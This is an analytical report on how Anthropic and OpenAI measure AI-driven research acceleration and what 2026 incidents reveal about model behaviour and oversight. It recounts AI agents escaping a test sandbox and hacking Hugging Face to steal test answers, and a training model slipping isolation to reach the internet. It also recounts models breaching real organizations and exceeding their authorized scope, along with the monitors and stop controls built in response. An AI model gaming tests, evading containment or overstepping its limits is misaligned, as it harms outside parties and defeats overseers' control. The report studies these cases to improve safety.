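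Anthropic had four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused the bend. The best was that it could trace the gains to specific discoveries that human researchers had made without meaningful help from the models available at the time. Anthropic had also investigated early claims that Mythos Preview was responsible for large research gains, and those claims had not held up. This is much better evidence than a general impression, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing what the discoveries were.

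Anthropic also pointed out that Mythos Preview's score on the index reflects the work of the people and models that built it, not its own work on its successors. This is a fair reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview, but it also means that the index can show a model's effect on research only once later models exist. By then the company may have been using the model for months.

Anthropic estimated that the model made its staff about four times as productive, but argued that progress does not speed up by the same factor. This is plausible, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Suppose that, with computing power fixed, the speed of progress is proportional to research labor raised to a power *a*. Quadrupling labor then multiplies the speed by 4^*a*. If *a* is 0.3, progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast. If *a* is 0.5, it becomes exactly twice as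 fast and reaches the threshold. Whether the model reaches the threshold could therefore depend on the value of *a*, which staff surveys do not measure.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that a true four-fold gain in productivity would be reason to expect full automation of AI research much sooner. Redwood considers surveys of staff and managers one of the best ways to measure such gains at present, especially for unreleased models, but it criticised Anthropic for leaving the meaning of the four-fold figure unclear. The gain matters a great deal if people finish the same tasks in a quarter of the time, but research may hardly be faster if the figure also includes many small tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

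The outside testers METR and Epoch AI, which had some access to Mythos Preview before release, tried it on an unpublished machine learning problem. It rediscovered four of the five main insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. That suggests an improvement at research itself, not only at writing code, though one problem is a very small sample.

### The findings from May to September

In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 raised no new question about the threshold because the model was no more capable than the company's best. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was still well below its human engineers at AI research and improving along the expected trend. METR's testing was consistent with this. In July, Anthropic found that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research staff and that AI had not dramatically accelerated progress. It reached a similar conclusion about Opus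 5.5 in September, when it saw no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI.

METR was less sure by the summer, when it disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold in its review of the August Risk Report. The two had used much of the same evidence, so they probably disagreed more about how to interpret it than about what the models had done.

### How the baseline decides the result

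To say that progress has doubled, a developer has to choose a baseline rate. Epoch's index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterward. The illustration below applies both rates to the same models.

| Normal rate | Rate needed for a doubling | A recent pace of 15 points a year is |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points a year (before April 2024) | 16 points a year | Almost a doubling |
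| 15 points a year (since April 2024) | 30 points a year | No acceleration at all |

Measured against the earlier baseline, the field has been close to the threshold for two years, but against the later one, progress would have to be twice as fast as it is now to reach it. New model tests could not settle which baseline is right, because both comparisons use the same scores.

This is only an illustration. Anthropic's policy defines its threshold in terms of "aggregate capabilities" and does not name Epoch's index or any other measure, although Anthropic used the index for Mythos Preview. The policy's baseline is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help, whichever is higher.

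To apply that rule to the table, Anthropic would have to decide when AI began to contribute significantly to AI research. If AI had not done so by 2026, the recent rate of 15 points a year counts as human progress, and the threshold is 30 points a year. If AI has contributed significantly since 2024, the fastest recorded human rate is 8 points a year, and a rate of 16 might be enough, depending on how fast Anthropic thinks people would have progressed without AI.

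Anthropic can cross the threshold only if AI plausibly caused much of the acceleration. If it credits people instead, the threshold isn't crossed, and the faster pace raises the baseline for every later comparison if it lasts for three generations of models. A company that was slow to recognize AI's contribution would therefore keep raising its own threshold, even if it made each decision honestly. Publishing the baseline as a number before testing the next model would prevent this.

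### Counting code and counting leadership

Anthropic also publishes figures from its own operations. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May 2026, and that each engineer contributed about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter as before.

Anthropic warns that the eight-fold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. If Claude uses twice as many lines as a person for the same job, finished work has risen only four-fold. The 80% figure shows who wrote the code but not who decided what to write, and engineers still direct and review the work. It also cannot rise above 100%, so it will soon stop showing change even if research keeps getting faster.

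In September, Anthropic published a measure closer to the threshold, estimating that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude carried the work forward under human supervision, which is more than helping an engineer but less than full automation.

A rise that fast deserves attention, but Claude leading 26% of the work is well short of enough, on its own, to double the speed of research. If the figure is a share of working time and Claude finishes everything it leads instantly, the remaining 74% still takes as long as before, so research becomes 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude would have to lead half the work to double the speed. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

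Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. While preparing the Opus 4.6 system card, it also used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software used to test the model, often under time pressure. Anthropic did not think this created a significant risk, because it had found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had dangerous aims. But it warned that staff may come to accept changes they do not fully understand. This matters more as models improve, because a model capable enough to cross the threshold would also be better able to influence the evidence about whether it had.

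### OpenAI's research intern

The automated research intern that OpenAI announced in September 2026 works under human direction. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. A success rate that includes tasks completed with help is a poor measure of what the agents can do alone. For example, if agents succeeded at 40 out of 100 such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 20 without help. The intervention rate would be useful to publish regularly because it bears directly on how much a model can do without a person approving each step.

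OpenAI can announce such an intern without having crossed either of its self-improvement thresholds. The Critical threshold is fully automated research, and an intern that needs supervision clearly falls short of that.

It is less clear how the milestone relates to High, which depends on how much a model helps the whole research staff. An agent that can do several days of an expert's work sounds at least as useful as the mid-career engineer in OpenAI's definition, who would also need help at times. But the agent might do this for only a few kinds of task, and then most researchers would gain little. To show how the milestone fits with its later High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI would need to publish how much each research team gained, not only the hardest tasks its agents can complete.

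Records of real work are still a valuable check on benchmarks because Naam found a large gap between the two. Their weakness is that the developer chooses which tasks to hand over, decides what counts as success, and usually publishes only the totals.

### A threshold crossed on a forecast

In November 2026, two months after finding no sustained doubling, Anthropic used a forecast to conclude that it had met its threshold for automated research, according to the company filing that Zinner quotes. A forecast avoids the delay built into the index, but it makes the conclusion harder to check. An outsider would need to know which measure Anthropic projected, what baseline it used, and how much of the expected acceleration it attributed to AI, because changing any one of these could reverse the result.

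The decision gives outsiders a stronger claim to that information, because significantly redacted Risk Reports must have outside review when they cover models that cross this threshold. Anthropic must choose a reviewer who has good reasons to be candid and no financial interest in the company. It will ask the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days and may not restrict what the reviewer publishes, except for confidential information.

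These terms are better than the ones METR had for the February report. Under that pilot arrangement, Anthropic could veto publication, though it did not use the veto and removed nothing. The review also took from March 6 to April 27. By the time METR finished its assessment of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which the review does not cover. Even a 30-day review could be out of date by the time it is finished if models improve as quickly as Anthropic now expects.

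## What operating records and incidents show

METR accepted that Claude Opus 4.6 had not automated AI research partly because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that it had. Developers usually use a model's record this way, to check a rating they have already made. In the second half of 2026, however, several of the strictest limits on frontier models followed from what models had done, and capability thresholds explain only some of those limits.

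### What one incident can refute

OpenAI allows its risk assessments to draw on monitoring after release, investigations of serious incidents and experience with other deployed models, but it is difficult to decide what conclusions such evidence supports.

Suppose a developer claims that its model attacks outside systems at most once in a million runs. If the claim is true, the chance of seeing even one attack in 3,000 runs is about 0.3%, so a single attack is strong evidence against it. But 3,000 runs without an attack would not confirm the claim, because they would only put the rate below about 0.1%, a thousand times the claimed rate.

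An incident does not always disprove a developer's safety claim. If a developer claimed only that attacks occur at a rate of one in 2,000 runs, one attack in 3,000 runs would be consistent with that claim. A count of incidents also means little without the number of runs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, described the July break-in at Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Eighty incidents would be a rate of one in 125,000 over ten million runs, but one in 125 over 10,000 runs. Either rate would be far too high if the incidents could have been catastrophic.

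An incident is direct evidence of capability because the model actually did the task. It also shows that the model had the necessary access, which often surprises its developer. What the incident shows about the model's propensity to act that way depends on what people had told it to do.

### The July incident

Before July 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. It focused its monitoring on the uses it considered most dangerous, which were internal deployments of frontier models and large runs of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks well). It did not monitor all other runs in which a model used tools.

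That month, Sol and a more capable unreleased model were taking a cybersecurity test in a locked-down environment. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) describes how they escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. METR, which investigated the incident and reported in August, thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

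This cooperation makes a count of clean runs weaker evidence of safety, because agents that influence one another are not independent trials. If 3,000 clean runs come from three groups of 1,000 agents, and all the agents in a group always behave the same way, the developer has observed only three independent trials. The 95% upper bound on the chance that a group misbehaves is then 63%, compared with 0.1% per run if all 3,000 were independent.

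OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided for each kind of work whether it could safely resume. The two-week pause in training followed.

OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards it then used for customers would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI gave its models more freedom in its own research than customers could. This is partly because a proper test of a dangerous skill has to draw out the model's full ability, which makes the test itself a dangerous use of the model. A clean record with customers, whose requests pass through filters, is weak evidence about what will happen in such a test.

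### Had the July models already reached Critical?

Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, several critics told Nolan that the July models appeared to have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought at least the unreleased model had reached it. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, pointed out that the agents had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

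Johnson also gave reasons OpenAI might disagree. A model can reach Critical by developing attacks "of all severity levels", and the July attack may not have included the most severe kind, such as taking full control of an operating system. That route also requires success against many hardened systems, whereas the incident involved only a few known targets.

The framework's other route, devising a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal, fits the incident better, because nobody had asked these agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI could still argue that the targets were not hardened, or that an attack by hundreds of agents does not show what one model can do. The second argument is weak, because an attacker with access to the model could also run hundreds of copies.

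OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the level. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a review with outside advisers, followed by a technical report. Its later statements suggest that it did not consider the July models Critical. In August, OpenAI said that Astra had taken no part in the attack, and in September it called Astra the first model it was designating Critical. An earlier model could still have met the definition without receiving the designation.

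The public evidence should have made it hard to rule out that the July models were Critical, though it doesn't prove that they were. In August, after only a few days of tests, OpenAI acted on Astra because it couldn't rule out Critical. It also paused much of its work after the July incident, but the pause was voluntary, so OpenAI was free to decide when it had done enough. A Critical finding would have obliged OpenAI to specify a standard for safeguards before continuing.

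The incident also revived a dispute from February, when critics said that OpenAI lacked the required misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI relied on the looser reading of its rule, saying that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. Five months later, OpenAI's agents reportedly operated on their own for days. This doesn't refute OpenAI's claim about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it shows that an argument based on what models can't do can become outdated within months.

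### Tests that reached real targets

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organizations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches occurred in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. According to Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026), Mythos 5 also uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems.

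Meta had a similar failure. According to a news report reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026), a model Meta was developing hacked another organization's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the model's environment.

These incidents refute claims about a model's access more clearly than claims about its tendency to exceed instructions. If testers tell a model to attack a mock target and a mistake exposes a real one, the model can cause a real breach while trying only to follow its instructions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, however, targeted a company that was not part of their task.

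The delay is a problem for anyone who relies on operating records. The earliest of Anthropic's evaluations took place at least three months before the disclosure, and until then an outsider would have had no reason to think anything had gone wrong in them.

In August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On August 31, however, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. Anthropic could attribute its July incidents to faulty test setups rather than misaligned models, but it still judged a pause necessary.

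### The September pause

After July, OpenAI isolated its training environments more strictly and monitored them more closely. On September 20, a model in training got past the isolation by exploiting a configuration error, gained limited access to the internet and queried an outside chatbot. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

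OpenAI stopped the run and then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese account of the company's later disclosures. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

Although the incident involved only a few messages to a chatbot, eleven days may have been reasonable because other training runs depended on similar isolation and could have failed in the same way. A more capable model, or one with a more harmful aim, might have done more damage through the same opening.

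InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that the pause weakened its competitive position and that it could not know whether other developers applied comparable standards. Anthropic cited the same collective-action problem when it rewrote its policy, although in this case OpenAI paused alone.

### Decisions based on propensity

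By the end of September, OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). At the start of that month, OpenAI had called the earlier Astra model its most aligned to date and said it was far more likely than Sol to stay within scope.

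GPT-6.1 Astra therefore fell short on a quality for which OpenAI had just praised its predecessor, Astra. Anyone who had given GPT-6.1 Astra the same autonomy as Astra because of Astra's results would have been proved wrong within weeks. The Preparedness Framework sets no threshold for propensity, but OpenAI can treat poor alignment results as evidence that its safeguards are insufficient.

OpenAI also withdrew a model built for long-horizon tasks from internal use and later restored it under monitoring. To justify restoring a model this way, a developer needs to show that it can notice and stop misbehavior in time, which may be easier than showing that the model no longer tends to misbehave. Any clean record that follows is evidence only of how the model behaves under monitoring, so it would not justify removing the monitoring.

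### Two generations and two opposite results

The UK's AI Security Institute compared Astra with Sol in a simulation. Before Astra's release, and with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

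These figures come from a controlled test. They show what might happen if the filters failed or somebody removed them, not how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use. Developers remove safeguards when they test capability, and the July incident occurred under those conditions.

The test that OpenAI had cited in Astra's favor gave the opposite ranking. Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed that test in response to the Hugging Face incident, using the hardest tasks from the same cybersecurity evaluation. Astra solved some of them legitimately. In another OpenAI test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had rejected an action.

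Both sets of results could be right, because the tests measured different things. OpenAI counted attempts, while the institute counted completed attacks, which require skill as well as a tendency to attack. If both models attempted the attack in 30% of the institute's runs, but Sol completed one attempt in five and Astra nearly all of them, the results would be about 6% and 29% despite the models' equal tendency to attack. Alternatively, Astra may have attempted the attack far more often than Sol. Publishing the number of attempts as well as completions would help distinguish these explanations.

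The situations also differed. OpenAI had trained Astra to respect security restrictions, and its test closely resembled the incident that had prompted much of that work. The model may have learned to behave well in similar situations without behaving equally well in a different simulation. The institute also tested a pre-release version, which may have differed from the one customers received.

For someone deciding how much to trust a new model, the rate of harm matters more than its cause. A company that gave Sol broad access in an environment like the institute's, and then gave Astra the same access, would have had more than four times as many completed attacks with Astra as with Sol. In OpenAI's test, however, Sol's behavior would have been a far too pessimistic guide to Astra's. A predecessor's record can therefore make a new model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on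 the setting.

### Safety cases for training

In September, OpenAI began to describe how evidence about behavior could inform its decisions before a model is finished. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star." OpenAI acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability.

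The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express summarizes several of the recommendations:

- Developers should avoid rewarding a model for completing a task by cheating, and should penalize attempts to exploit the test environment.
- They should track how often models recognize tests, and set levels at which this would block further progress.
- Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide it.
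- Developers should attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model, after checking that this is safe.
- They should keep agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them.

The last recommendation, tamper-proof log storage, improves the operating record because an agent that can edit its own logs can make a failed run look clean. Such storage lets investigators return to the evidence later, though it doesn't ensure that anyone notices the failure.

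The blocking level for test recognition is unusual because it would not be tied to a dangerous skill. A model that often recognizes tests may not be dangerous, but its good behavior in tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. These are nonbinding guidelines for reinforcement learning, and they do not cover deployment.

### Reviews at three stages

On November 18, OpenAI extended the approach to research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model now has to pass a review before each of these stages. The table combines the company's outline with IT之家's account and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

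| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments without live internet | Several layers of isolation, and an automatic stop if monitoring detects internet access |
| Internal deployment | More of the internet, staff messages, code and internal systems | Alignment tests, blocks on dangerous actions and close monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to | Protection against misuse and misalignment at scale |

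Each stage gives the model more opportunity to cause harm, and a clean record in research may show only that the isolation worked. Developers therefore have good reason to require new evidence of alignment before internal deployment, when isolation can no longer be the main safeguard.

OpenAI also built a control that halts research models' output within 35 seconds of a stop order. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so individual research teams do not have to build their own.

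When OpenAI replayed the July incident through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, Business Today reports. Even if staff had taken the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows to rule out a false alarm, they could have stopped the agents about an hour after the escape.

This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after learning what the agents had done, so detecting the same behavior in a replay is easier than detecting something new. The 15-minute alert in September is better evidence because nobody knew in advance what the model would do. A faster model could also cause harm in much less than 30 hours.

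### Checking a clean internal record

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, will soon assess four claims about OpenAI's models, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One is that the models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and another is that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

How strongly a clean record suggests that a model has not attempted subversion depends heavily on how likely investigators were to detect an attempt. Suppose they start with a 20% chance that the model has attempted subversion once. If they would detect such an attempt 90% of the time and they find nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If they would detect it 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 15%.

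Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Thezvi welcomes the project but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

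### What 14 days could detect

As part of its measures of November 30, Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. He describes the company's voluntary actions as first steps, "which we hope to formalize over time", toward legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

What Anthropic could learn in that time depends on how it uses the model. If nobody used or tested it, the wait would only cause delay. Suppose staff give the model 10,000 other tasks a day and monitors catch every obvious failure. The table shows the rarest failure that would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. It also shows how many of the flaws hidden on the first day would have surfaced, assuming each is equally likely to surface on any given day and takes 60 days on average.

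| Wait | Rarest obvious failure likely to appear | Hidden first-day flaws discovered |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1 in 47,000 tasks | 21% |
| 60 days | 1 in 200,000 tasks | 63% |
| 90 days | 1 in 300,000 tasks | 78% |

At 43,000 tasks a day, Anthropic could learn as much about obvious failures in 14 days as it would in 60 days at the original rate. Heavier use would not reveal hidden flaws sooner unless people also looked harder for them. A model also can't finish a month-long task in 14 days, so Anthropic would miss problems that appear only late in such tasks.

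Detection times varied widely in the incidents of 2026. OpenAI realized on July 20 that its agents had probably carried out the attack of July 11 to 13, so a 14-day wait would have been long enough to detect it, even before OpenAI improved its monitoring. The September breach took minutes to detect. But Anthropic disclosed the break-ins from its misconfigured tests months after the first of those tests, so a 14-day wait might have ended before anyone knew about the break-ins.

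Two weeks of good behavior on other work would also be weak evidence of how a misaligned model would behave once the wait ended and it could influence its successors' training. Anthropic could get better evidence by using the wait to run realistic simulations in which the model appears to be training a successor, though a capable model might recognize them.

The wait's main advantage is that it applies to every new frontier model, so Anthropic doesn't first have to decide correctly whether the model has crossed a threshold. The length of the wait would affect the pace of development. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 about two months later. At that rate, a 60-day wait would largely prevent a model from helping to build its immediate successor, while a 14-day wait would leave about three-quarters of the interval for that work.

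Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to other priorities, including alignment. Amodei said the delay was not a response to a particular incident, whereas OpenAI's pauses in July and September followed incidents.

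A delay made in advance is better if the company uses it well, because nobody has to be harmed first. But as Anthropic has announced them, both the delay and the 14-day wait last for a period of time rather than until Anthropic obtains a particular result. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a stricter rule that Amodei has suggested for the industry. Under this rule, a developer whose model reached a capability threshold would need evidence of specific safety properties before advancing or deploying it, however long that took.
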